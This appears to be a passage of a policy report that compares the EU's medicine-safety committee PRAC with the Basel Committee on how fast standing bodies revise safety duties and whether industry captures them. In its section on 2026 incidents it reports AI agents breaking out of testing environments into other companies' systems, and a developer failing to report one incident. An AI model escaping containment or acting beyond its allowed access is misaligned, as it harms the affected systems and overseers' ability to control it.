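A *signal* is information that suggests a new or changed link between a medicine and a harm and is strong enough to justify investigation. Many signals start in EudraVigilance, EMA's database of suspected side effects. According to EMA's *2025 Annual Report on EudraVigilance* (2026), the database received nearly 1.8 million reports in 2025 about medicines already in use. Because no committee could read them all, reviewers use statistics to decide what to examine.

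One common statistic is the *reporting odds ratio*. Suppose that EudraVigilance holds 1,000 reports about a new medicine, and 20 of them mention liver failure. Among a million reports about other medicines, 2,000 mention it. The ratio is

> (20 ÷ 980) ÷ (2,000 ÷ 998,000) ≈ 10

The odds that a report mentions liver failure are thus about ten times as high for the new medicine as for the others. This doesn't mean the medicine makes liver failure ten times as likely. The reports don't show how many people took it without trouble, patients who need it may already have weak livers, and a newspaper story may have prompted doctors to report cases they would otherwise have ignored. EMA's *Guideline on good pharmacovigilance practices (GVP) Module IX* (2017) therefore tells reviewers to use clinical judgement. They needn't pursue every high ratio and may pursue a combination of medicine and harm that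 the statistics didn't flag.

The guideline sets these standard deadlines for the steps that follow.

| Step | Who acts | Standard deadline |
|---|---|---|
| Validation | EMA or a member state | None |
| Confirmation | PRAC rapporteur or a member state | 30 days after receiving the validated signal |
| Priority-setting | PRAC | The end of the meeting that discusses the signal |
| Request for data | EMA | Two working days after PRAC decides |
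| Reply | The company | Two months |
| Assessment | The rapporteur, then PRAC | Two months |
| Endorsement, for medicines with an EU-wide authorisation | CHMP | Its next meeting, two weeks after PRAC's |
| Publication | EMA | One month after PRAC adopts its recommendation |

**Validation** is a first check that the evidence justifies more work. EMA does this check for active substances found in at least one medicine with an EU-wide authorisation, and the member states divide the rest among themselves. In the liver example, a reviewer would remove duplicate reports, see whether the leaflet already mentions liver failure, and read the individual cases. A case where the patient recovered after stopping the medicine and fell ill again on restarting it is much stronger evidence than one where the patient was also taking three other medicines.

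Next, the PRAC rapporteur for the medicine, or the responsible member state, decides whether PRAC needs to discuss the signal. This step is called *confirmation*, though it doesn't confirm that the medicine caused the harm. The rapporteur might decline to confirm a signal if another procedure is already dealing with the problem, but has to give PRAC the reasons.

These filters remove nearly all potential signals. In 2025, EMA reviewed 1,201 potential signals in detail, while PRAC took up 60 confirmed signals, an average of five a month. EMA had validated 33 of the 60 and member states the other 27. With so few cases, PRAC can spend time on each one, but its performance depends heavily on the reviewers who decide which signals to pass on.

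At its meeting, PRAC sets priorities by asking how severe and reversible the harm is, how many people take the medicine, and what would happen to them if they stopped. It can widen the inquiry to similar medicines. If PRAC needs more data, EMA asks the company for it, typically as a review of everything the company has from clinical trials, scientific papers and reports of side effects. The rapporteur then writes a preliminary assessment, and the company and the other PRAC members can comment on it. Some signals need several rounds of this.

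PRAC might recommend a new warning in the leaflet, a letter to doctors, educational material or a further study by the company. It can also decide that routine monitoring is enough, or propose a full review of whether the medicine should stay on the market. The standard timetable, with one round of questions, takes roughly six months from a validated signal to CHMP's endorsement. PRAC can go faster when the first evidence is strong enough to act on alone.

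The recommendation is still not a legal act. For a medicine with an EU-wide authorisation, the company normally applies to change the terms by a date that PRAC sets, and the Commission then amends the authorisation. The Commission has two months after receiving EMA's opinion to make some major changes, such as adding a warning that certain patients must not take the medicine. For many others it has up to a year, and the company can use the new wording in the meantime. National authorities amend the authorisations that they granted themselves.

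EU law requires a company to keep its product information up to date with scientific knowledge, including the recommendations that EMA publishes, so it can't safely ignore PRAC while it waits for a formal decision. EMA publishes the agreed wording of new warnings in every official EU language, so makers of generics can adopt the same text.

In July 2025, the Commission abolished one part of the 2017 procedure, the separate notices that companies had to send the authorities about certain signals they found. The notices were part of a pilot that began in 2018, in which companies had to monitor EudraVigilance for selected substances. EMA planned to update the guideline in 2026 to reflect the change. Companies still have to report urgent problems.

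### When six months is too long

If a company learns of a safety problem that may need immediate action, such as unexpected deaths in a trial, it has to notify EMA and the national authorities within three working days. The regulators can discuss the problem through a rapid alert system before PRAC's next meeting. EMA also allows protective measures, such as a warning to doctors, before PRAC completes its formal assessment.

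The most serious cases go to a *referral*, a formal review that can end in the suspension or withdrawal of a medicine throughout the EU. Directive 2010/84 created a faster version for safety emergencies. A member state or the Commission starts this faster review when, for instance, it is considering suspending a medicine or banning its supply because of safety data, or when a company has stopped selling a medicine because of a safety concern.

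Suppose France learns of several deaths from liver failure and wants to suspend the new medicine. It can do so on its own territory at once, but it must tell the Commission, EMA and the other member states by the next working day. The Commission can also ask all member states to take temporary measures. PRAC then reviews the evidence, with a public hearing if there is time, and must make a recommendation within 60 days of receiving the information, or sooner if it agrees on a shorter deadline.

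If the medicine has an EU-wide authorisation, CHMP has 30 days to adopt an opinion. The Commission then has 15 days to draft a binding decision, which it puts to a committee of member states before adopting. If the case involves only national authorisations, a group of national authorities takes CHMP's place. The member states carry out the group's agreement if it is unanimous, and the Commission decides if there is only a majority.

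For a routine signal, PRAC usually asks whether a medicine causes a certain harm and what to tell patients. In an urgent referral, it also has to judge whether the benefits still outweigh the risks. Suspending a cancer medicine can kill patients it would have helped, so speed alone is not a good measure of PRAC's work.

### What the pharmaceutical reform changes

The European Union has just rewritten the laws behind this system. The Parliament and the member governments reached a political agreement on 11 December 2025, according to EMA's *Reform of the EU pharmaceutical legislation*. The Brussels Times' *New EU medicine rules promise access boost but raise industry tensions* (2026) reported on 28 September that the governments had adopted the package. According to EPTRI's *New EU Pharmaceutical Legislation adopted* (2026), the Parliament gave its final approval on 25 November, and Regulation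 2026/2648 and Directive 2026/2649 appeared in the EU's Official Journal on 3 December and enter into force on 23 December 2026. Most of their provisions apply from December 2028, so PRAC will mostly keep working under the present law for two more years.

EMA will keep only two of its five committees for human medicines, PRAC and CHMP, according to Europa Press' *La UE publica la reforma farmacéutica, que se aplicará en su mayoría* (2026). EPTRI, a European network for research on children's medicines, worries that EMA will lose dedicated, permanent expertise on children as a result. Working parties under CHMP can supply some of that expertise.

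The number of patient and health-professional representatives on PRAC will double, but they will have no more votes than before. Under the final compromise text in the Council of the European Union's *Regulation laying down Union procedures for the authorisation and supervision* (2026), two patient members will share one vote and two health professionals will share another. If every member state fills its seat, PRAC will have 37 members but still only 35 votes. The extra members may bring knowledge of more diseases and can persuade others, but the national agencies will remain in control.

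The compromise text also bars committee members from having interests in the pharmaceutical or medical devices industry that could affect their impartiality. Members must declare their interests every year and sit out any item on which EMA finds a conflict. In exceptional cases, an expert with a conflict may offer observations but may not take part in the discussion or the decision.

The reform doesn't change PRAC's basic position. CHMP must still rely on PRAC's safety assessments, and the Commission still takes the binding decisions. But another part of the reform could add to PRAC's work. Europa Press reports that EMA's time limit for evaluating a new medicine will fall from 210 days to 180. If the shorter evaluations leave more questions open, PRAC will have to answer them after patients have started taking the medicine.

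### How the two bodies compare

| | Basel Committee | PRAC |
|---|---|---|
| What it revises | General standards for banks | Duties and warnings for a medicine or group of medicines |
| Who decides | Central banks and bank supervisors | National appointees, independent experts, patients and health professionals |
| Decision rule | Consensus | Consensus if possible, otherwise a majority |
| Main data | Supervisors' information, banks' impact calculations, public comments | Reports of side effects, clinical trials, scientific studies, company reviews |
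| Legal force | None until a country adopts the standard | A recommendation that can lead to a binding EU or national decision |
| Funding | Secretariat from the Bank for International Settlements, staff mostly from members | EMA's budget, mostly fees from companies |

The most important difference between the two committees for judging standing bodies is what they revise. A badly chosen risk weight in the Basel Committee's standards can affect thousands of banks, while a mistaken PRAC warning affects the patients and makers of particular medicines. PRAC also gets far more practice, since it deals with dozens of signals a year and can often see later whether new evidence supports its decision. The Basel Committee completes a major overhaul of its capital standards about once a decade.

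PRAC's record is weak evidence about whether a committee can write good general rules, because PRAC doesn't write the general rules for medicines. Legislators set the main duties, the Commission adds detail, and EMA publishes the guidelines. The Commission also removed the separate signal notices from the law when they proved unnecessary. A committee that revised the tests applied to every frontier model would do work more like the Basel Committee's.

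Neither the Basel Committee nor PRAC can impose a duty on a company by itself. But EU law sets out how a PRAC recommendation can become a binding decision, with deadlines for most of the steps. A Basel standard has an agreed adoption date, but whether a country meets it depends on that country's own law-making procedure.

The two bodies' funding makes them dependent in different ways. The Bank for International Settlements belongs to central banks and earns most of its income from banking services for them, so the Basel Committee doesn't rely on fees from the commercial banks its standards affect, but it does rely on its members to lend it staff. EMA gets most of its money from fees that companies pay, partly for assessing and monitoring their own medicines. The compromise text acknowledges the risk to public trust and stresses that EMA is still a public authority. Because the law makes the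 fees compulsory, a company can't withhold them to punish PRAC for an unwelcome recommendation, whereas a private verifier's client could take its business elsewhere.

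## How fast standing bodies and legislatures respond

PRAC has changed a medicine's warnings within days, while the Basel Committee has often needed years to agree on a standard. These two standing bodies differ more in speed than committees and legislatures usually do, so speed depends at least as much on the kind of duty being revised as on who revises it.

### Measuring the lag

*Lag* here means the time between the first public evidence of a problem and the day a body settles the text of a new duty. The Basel Committee settles a text when it publishes a final standard, PRAC when it recommends a change, and a legislature when its law receives the final signature. Companies may not have to comply until much later, so the table lists the compliance date separately.

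| Change | First public evidence | Text settled | Lag | Takes effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Basel Committee** | | | | |
| First capital accord | Mexico's debt crisis, August 1982 | July 1988 | 71 months | End of 1992 |
| Basel II | Federal Reserve criticism of the accord, February 1998 | June 2004 | 76 months | From end of 2006 |
| Market-risk changes | Credit markets seize up, August 2007 | July 2009 | 23 months | End of 2011 |
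| Basel III, main package | Lehman Brothers fails, September 2008 | December 2010 | 27 months | From 2013 |
| Basel III, completion | Same | December 2017 | 111 months | From 2023 |
| Crypto-asset standard | Committee's own warning, March 2019 | December 2022 | 45 months | 2026 |
| **PRAC** | | | | |
| AstraZeneca vaccine, clotting | Austria withdraws a batch, 7 March 2021 | 18 March 2021 | 11 days | Within weeks |
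| Semaglutide, eye condition | Hospital study, July 2024 | June 2025 | 11 months | Within months |
| Starch infusions, deaths in sepsis | Clinical trial, June 2012 | October 2013 | 16 months | December 2013 |
| **Legislatures** | | | | |
| US Toxic Substances Control Act | White House report, April 1971 | October 1976 | 66 months | 1977 |
| Overhaul of the same Act | Court rejects asbestos ban, October 1991 | June 2016 | 296 months | 2016 |
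| EU AI Act, general-purpose models | ChatGPT, November 2022 | June 2024 | 19 months | August 2025 |
| US Dodd-Frank Act | Lehman Brothers fails, September 2008 | July 2010 | 22 months | In stages |
| US Sarbanes-Oxley Act | Enron's bankruptcy, December 2001 | July 2002 | 8 months | In stages |
| US Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act | Deaths from a liquid medicine, October 1937 | June 1938 | 8 months | 1938 for new medicines |
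| New Zealand's ban on most semi-automatic guns | Christchurch shootings, 15 March 2019 | 11 April 2019 | 27 days | April 2019 |
| **Frontier AI** | | | | |
| Loss-of-control incidents | First disclosure, July 2026 | Nothing by 5 December 2026 | More than 4 months so far | – |

The starting dates are debatable. Measuring Basel III's lag from the credit crisis of August 2007 instead of the failure of Lehman Brothers increases it from 27 months to 40. The last three statutes were chosen for their speed, so they show what a legislature can do in an emergency but are a poor guide to an ordinary year. Every completed row also ended in a new duty, so the table omits problems that a body examined and dismissed, or never took up.

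### Basel: quick patches and slow overhauls

The first accord followed the debt crisis that began when Mexico announced it could not repay its foreign loans. Large American banks had lent heavily in Latin America and had little capital to absorb the losses. The Basel Committee discussed common capital standards for years without agreeing on one. In January 1987, American and British regulators announced a joint proposal, so other countries' banks might face rules their supervisors hadn't helped to write. The Committee published a draft that December and the final accord seven months later.

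Basel II took even longer, although the Committee knew about the problem. By February 1998 Alan Greenspan, who chaired the US Federal Reserve, was publicly describing how banks repackaged and sold loans to reduce their required capital by more than they reduced their risk. The Committee published its first proposal in June 1999, a second in January 2001 and a third in April 2003. The second drew more than 250 replies. The final text came out in June 2004, 76 months after Greenspan's remarks, and the Committee spent the last 60 of those months negotiating over its proposals.

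The Basel Committee moved much faster after August 2007, when banks began to lose far more on the assets they held for trading than their models had predicted. Within two years it patched the existing method by requiring banks to calculate their possible losses a second time, using data from a period of severe stress. It published a full replacement in January 2016 and had to revise it in January 2019.

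Basel III followed the same pattern. With governments demanding action after the crash, the Committee agreed on higher minimum capital and new liquidity requirements in 27 months. It postponed the dispute over banks' internal models and took seven more years to agree on the 72.5 per cent floor. Even 27 months would be a long time in frontier AI, since the top score on Epoch AI's capabilities index would rise by about 31 points in that time at the pace Epoch AI measured.

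The Committee had a chance to act on crypto-assets before a crisis. It warned banks about them in March 2019, when banks owned very few, and published a standard 45 months later, after two rounds of consultation. The standard sets a risk weight of 1,250 per cent for bitcoin and similar assets, so a bank with a holding of 100 needs 100 × 1,250% × 8% = 100 in capital, enough to cover the whole holding. In July 2024 the Committee tightened the conditions under which stablecoins, tokens meant to keep a steady price, qualify for more lenient treatment. It also moved the starting date from 2025 to 2026. In November 2025, before the standard had taken effect, the Committee agreed to speed up a review of parts of it.

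The Basel Committee can revise a standard fairly soon after finishing it, but it takes a long time to produce the first version. Governments then add further delay when they write its standards into national law.

### PRAC: days, months and sometimes years

On 7 March 2021 Austria stopped using one batch of AstraZeneca's COVID-19 vaccine after one recipient died and another fell ill with blood clots. Denmark suspended the vaccine altogether four days later, and Germany, France, Italy and Spain followed on 15 March. PRAC held an extraordinary meeting on 18 March and concluded that the benefits still outweighed the risks. It also concluded that the vaccine might be linked to very rare clots combined with low blood platelets, and recommended a warning. On 7 April, a month after Austria stopped using the batch, PRAC said the clots should be listed as a very rare side effect.

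By early April, EudraVigilance held 222 reports of clots in the veins of the brain or abdomen from about 34 million vaccinated people in Europe, or roughly one for every 150,000. A committee watching a medicine with a few thousand users might have waited years for a single case. PRAC was quick partly because governments had given the same product to millions of people within weeks, and doctors were looking for side effects. It was still slower than several national governments, which could stop vaccinating on a suspicion while PRAC worked out whether it was right.

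The semaglutide case is closer to PRAC's normal work. Semaglutide is the drug in the diabetes medicine Ozempic and the weight-loss medicine Wegovy. In July 2024 Jimena Hathaway and colleagues published a study of patients at a specialist eye clinic in Boston, some of whom had developed NAION, a loss of blood supply to the optic nerve that can suddenly blind one eye. Among patients with diabetes, those prescribed semaglutide had about four times the risk of NAION of those on other medicines. Among overweight patients, they had more than seven times the risk.

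Patients at a specialist eye clinic are unusual, so those ratios might not have applied to other people. Larger studies using Danish and Norwegian health records appeared in December, Denmark's medicines agency asked for a European review, and PRAC opened one in January 2025. In June, PRAC concluded that NAION was a very rare side effect and recommended adding it to the product information. It estimated that the risk for adults with diabetes increased about twofold, or by one extra case for every 10,000 people treated for a year.

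About six of the 11 months passed before PRAC opened its review, and five afterwards. A faster committee could have warned patients in the summer of 2024, but it would have relied on a risk estimate about twice as high as the one PRAC eventually accepted, and some patients might have stopped a useful medicine as a result. But anyone who lost sight that autumn had no warning in the leaflet.

Routine signals follow a standard timetable of roughly six months, and many end in a change to the product information, as Pacurariu and colleagues (2014) found for PRAC's first 18 months and Potts and colleagues (2020) found for a longer period. Others end in no change. In July 2023 PRAC began examining reports of suicidal thoughts in people taking semaglutide and related medicines, and nine months later it decided that the evidence did not show a causal link.

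PRAC can also be slow when the evidence is strong and the remedy is drastic. In June 2012 a trial found that patients with severe sepsis were more likely to die if doctors gave them an infusion containing hydroxyethyl starch. A year later PRAC recommended suspending these infusions, but in October 2013 it recommended restricting them instead. The European Commission did not suspend them throughout the Union until 2022.

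### Legislatures, slow and fast

The US Toxic Substances Control Act is the standard example of a statute that took Congress decades to fix. It gave the Environmental Protection Agency power to restrict dangerous chemicals, but only by the "least burdensome" means. After ten years of preparation, the agency banned most uses of asbestos in 1989. In 1991 a federal appeals court struck down most of the ban, largely because the agency had not shown that milder measures would fail. The agency had little hope of banning other chemicals if it couldn't ban asbestos, and it practically stopped trying to ban those already on the market. Congress removed the "least burdensome" test in 2016, nearly 25 years after the ruling.

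A standing agency was in place the whole time, with the staff and the evidence, but it lacked the statutory power it needed, which only Congress could grant. Delegation therefore speeds up only the changes that the legislature thought to delegate.

The EU did much better with general-purpose AI, partly by luck, because it was still negotiating the AI Act when OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022. Legislators agreed on duties for such models in December 2023, and the Act entered into force in August 2024. But the duties applied only from August 2025, and the Commission could not enforce them until August 2026, 44 months after ChatGPT's release.

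The EU has also shown that it can amend the Act quickly. In November 2025 the Commission proposed postponing the duties for high-risk uses of AI, such as in hiring. Less than a year later, an amending law had moved them to 2027 and 2028 (Cornelißen, 2026, *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*). Legislators agreed more easily on giving companies extra time than they had on the duties themselves.

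Laws passed quickly usually follow a shock, and many draw on existing text. In 1937 a liquid medicine containing a poisonous solvent killed more than 100 Americans. Within eight months Congress required companies to show that new medicines were safe before selling them. It could act that quickly because senators had been arguing over a drug bill since 1933. New Zealand's parliament banned most semi-automatic weapons 27 days after the Christchurch shootings, in a law that mainly had to specify which guns people could no longer own.

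After the 2008 crash, Congress acted faster than the Basel Committee. President Obama signed the Dodd-Frank Act 22 months after Lehman Brothers failed, five months before the Committee published Basel III. But this comparison overstates how fast Congress was. A legislature can pass a law quickly by leaving the details to others, and the Act left hundreds of rules for agencies to write. Five years later, more than a third of those rules were still unfinished, according to the law firm Davis Polk.

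### The incidents of 2026

In July 2026 an AI agent from OpenAI broke out of its testing environment and entered another company's systems. *Europe Says Its AI Rules Are Enough* (Soares, 2026) reports that Anthropic and Google later disclosed similar incidents. The companies had been testing their models' hacking skills. Legislators and standing bodies then faced the question of what developers must do to contain a model during a test, and they faced it at the same time.

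Congress produced a bill first. Roll Call's *AI companies would need ‘kill switch’ under new bipartisan bill* (2026) reports that Representatives Ted Lieu, a Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican, introduced it on 23 July, days after the first disclosure. The bill would require developers of the most powerful models to be able to shut them down, and would let the Department of Homeland Security order a shutdown in certain emergencies. A company that ignored an order could pay up to $20 million a day. Even this quickly introduced bill would rely on a standing agency to define which companies, models and incidents the law covered.

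In August another Democrat, Suhas Subramanyam, pressed for a September committee vote on the FRONTIER Act and for new language on containing models (Kelley, *Dem lawmaker hopes to add AI containment language to FRONTIER Act*, 2026). By mid-September no AI safety bill seemed to have enough support to advance, because President Trump opposed new restrictions, the Speaker of the House said companies could regulate themselves, and Republican leaders in the Senate doubted that anything would get a vote soon (Roll Call, *AI threats confront a Congress far from erecting guardrails*, 2026). None of the three stronger bills of late 2026 had become law by 5 December. The closest thing to a new federal requirement was the SI Force's year-end deadline for hiring safety auditors.

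The EU had an advantage because its duties for the most powerful models already existed, and the Commission's enforcement powers began on 2 August, about two weeks after the first disclosure. Later that month the Commission used those powers for the first time, sending some developers formal questions about how they secured their models, how much access they gave outside testers and how they monitored use. Companies must answer, and one that ignores a repeated request risks a fine, according to Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*. Cornelißen adds that the Commission can fine a company for an incomplete or misleading answer.

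OpenAI and Anthropic had voluntarily handed over documents about the incidents. The AI Office judged these insufficient and sent both companies formal requests, Constantin (2026) wrote in October in *‘AI must remain under human direction’*, citing Euronews. On 9 October the Commission called a special meeting of the Scientific Panel to discuss loss of control, the difficulty of monitoring new models, and AI systems that improve themselves. The panel then contributed questions to the AI Office's requests. These covered every case in which a model had escaped containment, whether it had affected the EU, and what the companies had changed since, according to the European Commission's *AI Act scientific panel holds second regular meeting*.

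The special meeting took place about 12 weeks after the first disclosure, while PRAC met 11 days after Austria withdrew its batch of vaccine. The comparison is a little unfair, because the panel's 60 experts had been in office only since June, and PRAC had almost nine years of practice and a database full of reports. At its next regular meeting, on 23 November, the panel was still deciding the scope of its first work on loss of control and four other subjects.

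By early December the companies had a binding duty to answer the Commission's questions, but no legislature or standing body had adopted a new general duty on containing models during tests. The Commission was enforcing duties that the Parliament and the Council had agreed three years earlier, and these may not cover tests of unreleased models. Soares quotes the Commission's view that the duties apply "across the entire lifecycle of the model", from the start of the main training run. But Gianmarco Gori, a legal researcher, told her that the Act is product legislation, built around placing things on the market, and that its application to unreleased models is unsettled. Constantin reports that other lawyers argue the Act's exemption for research covers testing.

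If those lawyers are right, the AI Office is in the same position as the American agency that couldn't ban asbestos. It could keep asking questions, but it couldn't require better containment until the Parliament and the Council amended the Act. If the Commission is right, it can order a developer to reduce the risk, or restrict, withdraw or recall a model in the EU. Under Cornelißen's reading of the Act, it would normally start with a structured dialogue in which the company can offer commitments that the Commission may then make binding.

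The response times in the table also leave out the period when only the developer knows about an incident. One incident involving OpenAI's agents happened in May 2026, but the public didn't learn of it until September, when researchers published their findings. According to Soares, the Commission has acknowledged that OpenAI did not file the report the Act requires. No regulator can respond to an incident it hasn't heard about, so a reporting duty that companies obey could matter more to overall response time than how often a committee meets.

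### Why duties for single products move faster

PRAC's three cases took between 11 days and 16 months, and the Basel Committee's standards took between 23 months and nine years. Much of the difference comes from what each has to decide. PRAC asks whether one medicine causes one kind of harm, a question that a good study can come close to settling. The Basel Committee asks how much capital thousands of different banks should hold against losses that haven't happened yet. More data narrows that disagreement but never ends it, because part of the dispute is over how much lending to give up for more safety.

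The number of people who must agree also matters. Suppose each of the Basel Committee's 45 members has a 98 per cent chance of accepting a draft, independently of the others. The chance that all of them accept it is

> 0.98⁴⁵ ≈ 0.40

So a draft that nearly every member likes would still fail more than half the time, and the Committee would have to bargain and try again. Under the same assumption, PRAC, which can decide by a majority of its 35 votes, would almost never fail to approve one. Real members influence one another and trade concessions, so the figure only illustrates how hard unanimity is to reach.

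A mistake about one product is also easier to undo than one about a banking rule. A company can print a new leaflet, but banks may already have rearranged their lending around a bad risk weight, so the Basel Committee has good reason to study and consult before it decides. PRAC's hesitation over the starch infusions fits this explanation, because withdrawing a product from every hospital is much harder to reverse than printing a warning.

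PRAC is quick mainly because EU law already obliged companies to monitor their medicines and keep their product information up to date, so the committee only had to decide what that meant for a particular vaccine. In December 2008, the European Commission proposed the reform that created PRAC. Legislators passed it in December 2010, and the committee first met in July 2012. A full account of the time behind each of its quick warnings includes those 43 months.

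Governments have already acted quickly against individual AI models. In June 2026, the US Commerce Department used existing powers to impose export controls on Fable 5, which also covered Anthropic's Mythos 5, and lifted them within the month, according to Roll Call. Acting this quickly had a drawback. The controls covered only foreign nationals, but Anthropic could not check its users' nationality in real time, so it suspended access for everyone.

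The summer's incidents came from at least three developers with similar ways of testing, so an order against one would not have changed how the others tested. Acting on one model at a time suits faults specific to that model, but containment during tests needs a general duty. The record of both committees and legislatures suggests that writing such a duty from scratch takes a year or two, even under pressure. A body that already has the power to set one can skip the legislative part of that delay if its members can agree.

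## Whether industry captures the body that revises the rules

A body that revises safety duties will hear more from the companies it regulates than from anyone else. The companies will sometimes change its mind, and they will sometimes be right, so an industry getting what it asked for is not enough to show capture.

### What would count as proof

The economist George Stigler argued in *The theory of economic regulation* (1971) that an industry usually acquires its own regulation, which then works mainly for its benefit. Companies would like to use the government's power to forbid and compel. Stigler listed four things they ask for: subsidies, limits on new competitors, measures against substitute products, and fixed prices. He expected most industries to prefer limits on new competitors over subsidies, because newcomers would soon claim a share of any subsidy.

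Voters tolerate rules that favour an industry because each of them loses so little. By Stigler's figures, quotas on imported oil cost American consumers at least $5 billion a year, or about $25 a person, which is too little to make most people study oil policy. The gains went to a much smaller group of oil companies. Stigler also examined weight limits on lorries in the early 1930s, when railways were losing freight to them. Texas and Louisiana let a lorry carry 14,000 pounds if it served only one railway station, but only 7,000 pounds if it served two or more and so competed with the trains.

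Those limits came from state governments, and Stigler's theory applies to legislatures as much as to agencies. It therefore gives no reason to expect a statute to serve the public better than a committee's rules.

Stigler also told researchers to infer a policy's real purpose from its effects. Carpenter and Moss (2014), in *Preventing Regulatory Capture*, reject this method because every regulation benefits somebody, so a researcher who looks for winners will always find some. They give the example of an American limit on cotton dust in textile mills. Large firms stopped asking the government to change the limit once they had met it, and an economist concluded that they valued the rule as a barrier to newcomers. Carpenter and Moss answer that the rule might have survived because of inertia, public support or the difficulty of changing American law.

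Carpenter and Moss argue that anyone who alleges capture should first define the public interest in a way that critics could dispute. The accuser should then show evidence that policy moved away from that interest and towards the industry's, and that the industry acted deliberately, and effectively enough to have plausibly caused an appreciable part of the move. Carpenter and Moss accept that such a high standard will miss some real cases.

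Critics of standing bodies have long quoted an 1892 letter that records only what one interested lawyer expected, and contains no evidence of what the regulator did. In it, Richard Olney advised a railway president not to seek the repeal of the law behind the Interstate Commerce Commission, because he thought such a commission would come to share the railways' view as it grew older.

Capture also comes in degrees. Suppose a testing duty would prevent $10 billion of harm at a cost of $2 billion. If lobbying weakens the duty until it prevents only $5 billion, the public still gains $3 billion. Carpenter and Moss would call this capture *weak*, and it is a reason to repair the regulator. If the duty prevents only $1 billion at the same cost, the capture is *strong*. The public would then be better off with no duty or a new one, which can be a reason to abolish the regulator.

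The public interest is the hardest of the three elements to define. Carpenter, writing in ProMarket, suggests taking it from the statutes a regulator is supposed to carry out. The Basel Committee has no statute, but it published its aims for Basel II in 1999, so researchers can compare the result with those aims.

### Who shaped Basel II

Lall (2012) makes that comparison in *From failure to failure* and concludes that the Committee missed all three of its aims: to keep at least as much capital in the banking system as before, to treat banks more equally and to cover more of their risks. In one official study of American banks, those using the advanced form of internal models would have needed 15.5 per cent less capital on average. In a later study, such banks would have needed 26.7 per cent less, while banks using the standard weights would have needed 1.7 per cent more.

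To explain the gap, Lall uses *process tracing*, which means arranging documents, press reports and interviews by date to see whether the proposed cause came before the effect. He mainly suspects the Institute of International Finance (IIF), a lobby group for large banks. Peter Cooke, who chaired the Basel Committee from 1977 to 1988, co-founded the IIF, and later committee chairmen were on friendly terms with its managing director.

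The IIF asked regulators to recognise banks' own risk measurements in November 1997. The regulators were sceptical at first. Bank of England economists warned in 1998 of "significant hurdles", and the Committee's first proposal, in 1999, gave the idea only a few paragraphs. By mid-2000 every Committee member had accepted the idea, and the second proposal, in 2001, set it out in detail. Small banks and several developing countries then objected that only the largest banks could afford such models. An official of an American association of community banks said that by the time the association got involved, the approach was "already set in stone".

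Lall argues that whoever reaches the regulators first has an advantage, because regulators and banks invest time and money in a draft and become reluctant to abandon it. The large banks were first because they knew the regulators and heard about the agenda early. Lall expects this advantage to matter only when no legislature will examine the agreement closely afterwards.

Repackaged loans are another of his examples. The Committee first proposed a risk weight of 20 per cent for those with the best credit ratings. After banks complained, it cut the weight to 7 per cent for banks using advanced internal models, which reduced the capital required for a holding of 100 from 1.6 to 0.56. The Committee also dropped a proposed capital charge on credit derivatives, contracts that pay out if a borrower defaults. A former member later admitted that the industry had convinced the Committee to go too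 far, and that "in good times, it's hard to go against the banks."

This comes close to meeting Carpenter and Moss's test, since there was a stated public aim, an industry campaign, and a result that departed from the aim. The evidence is weakest on causation. Regulators had their own reasons to want weights that followed risk more closely, because the old ones required the same capital for a loan to a very safe company as for a loan to a shaky one. Some regulators might have adopted internal models without the IIF.

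Young (2012), in *Transnational regulatory capture?*, studied the same negotiations through archives and interviews and reached a less damning conclusion. He agrees that lobbyists had unprecedented access, but he found that access did not always bring influence, and that their influence sometimes made the rules stricter. His doctoral thesis, *Private sector influence and the international political economy of banking regulation* (2010), compared lobbying campaigns at the international level and in five countries. He traced events, ran statistical regressions, and used fuzzy-set qualitative comparative analysis, which scores how far each condition was present in each case and identifies combinations associated with success. No single condition was enough for a campaign to succeed, and disagreement among businesses strongly affected the outcome.

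The two researchers disagree partly because Lall starts with the aims that the Committee missed and works back to the lobbyists who benefited, while Young starts with the lobbying campaigns and asks which of them worked. Suppose a lobby group makes 20 requests and gets six. It will look powerful to someone who studies only those six, but someone who studies all 20 will see that it usually loses. Young's approach is the better guide to how often lobbying succeeds. It could still understate the damage if the successful requests were worth more to the banks than the rest combined, and internal models were worth a great deal.

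The Basel Committee keeps its negotiations secret, but a leak later allowed the trade journal Risk.net to report the positions of individual countries' regulators. In *The Political Economy of Financial Regulation*, Haselmann, Sarkar and colleagues (2022) combined these reports with other records and banks' published responses to Basel II and Basel III. The study covered regulators from Britain, the United States, Germany, France and Japan.

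A regulator was 30 per cent more likely to oppose a proposal if the country's largest banks opposed it. The effect was stronger when a proposal would hurt those banks but not their foreign rivals. Small banks' opinions made no difference, even in countries where they together had more of the market. The Committee diluted or substantially delayed 11 of the 30 issues studied.

They also found that regulators' speeches changed with their banks' interests. In October 2015, Andreas Dombret of Germany's central bank called a floor on the results of banks' internal models "a reasonable approach". In November 2016, during negotiations, he said that stopping the floor was one of Germany's two priorities.

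Haselmann and colleagues found that regulators who had once worked for large banks supported them most. A regulator might also side with a large bank because its failure would hurt the whole country. If that were the reason, regulators should be most protective where the largest banks matter most to the economy, but the researchers found no such pattern. They don't claim to have ruled out every innocent explanation, and showing that a regulator and a bank took the same position is weaker evidence than a record of the bank asking and the regulator agreeing.

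Their results also point to a flaw in the Basel Committee's decision rule. Because the committee needs every member's consent, a bank that wins over its own national regulator can block a proposal worldwide. Under majority voting, the bank would have to win over many more regulators.

Lall considers Basel III a failure too, because large banks again weakened several parts of it. Before the Committee settled the new minimum, the IIF predicted that raising capital requirements by two percentage points would cut economic output by 3.1 per cent within five years. An official study estimated the loss at 0.38 per cent, but the Committee still chose a modest increase. Even so, it raised the minimum for the best kind of capital from 2 per cent of risk-weighted assets to 7 per cent, including a new buffer. The banks also persuaded the Committee not to make the leverage ratio, a limit on borrowing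 that ignores risk weights, binding at first, but the Committee made it binding from 2018. This record fits weak capture much better than strong capture, because the banks ended up with less regulation than the Committee had planned but more than they had before.

### What banks did with their own models

A bank using an internal model could hold less capital against a loan if it estimated a lower risk of default. German supervisors approved these models one loan portfolio at a time from 2007, so for several years the same bank's estimates affected its required capital for some loans but not for others.

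*The Limits of Model-Based Regulation* (Behn, Haselmann and Vig, 2021) compares different banks' estimates of the same company's default risk in the same year. Estimates that affected a bank's capital requirements were 22 to 29 per cent lower than those that did not. For example, if a bank whose estimate did not affect its requirements expected 38 defaults among 10,000 such companies, a bank whose estimate did would report between 27 and 30.

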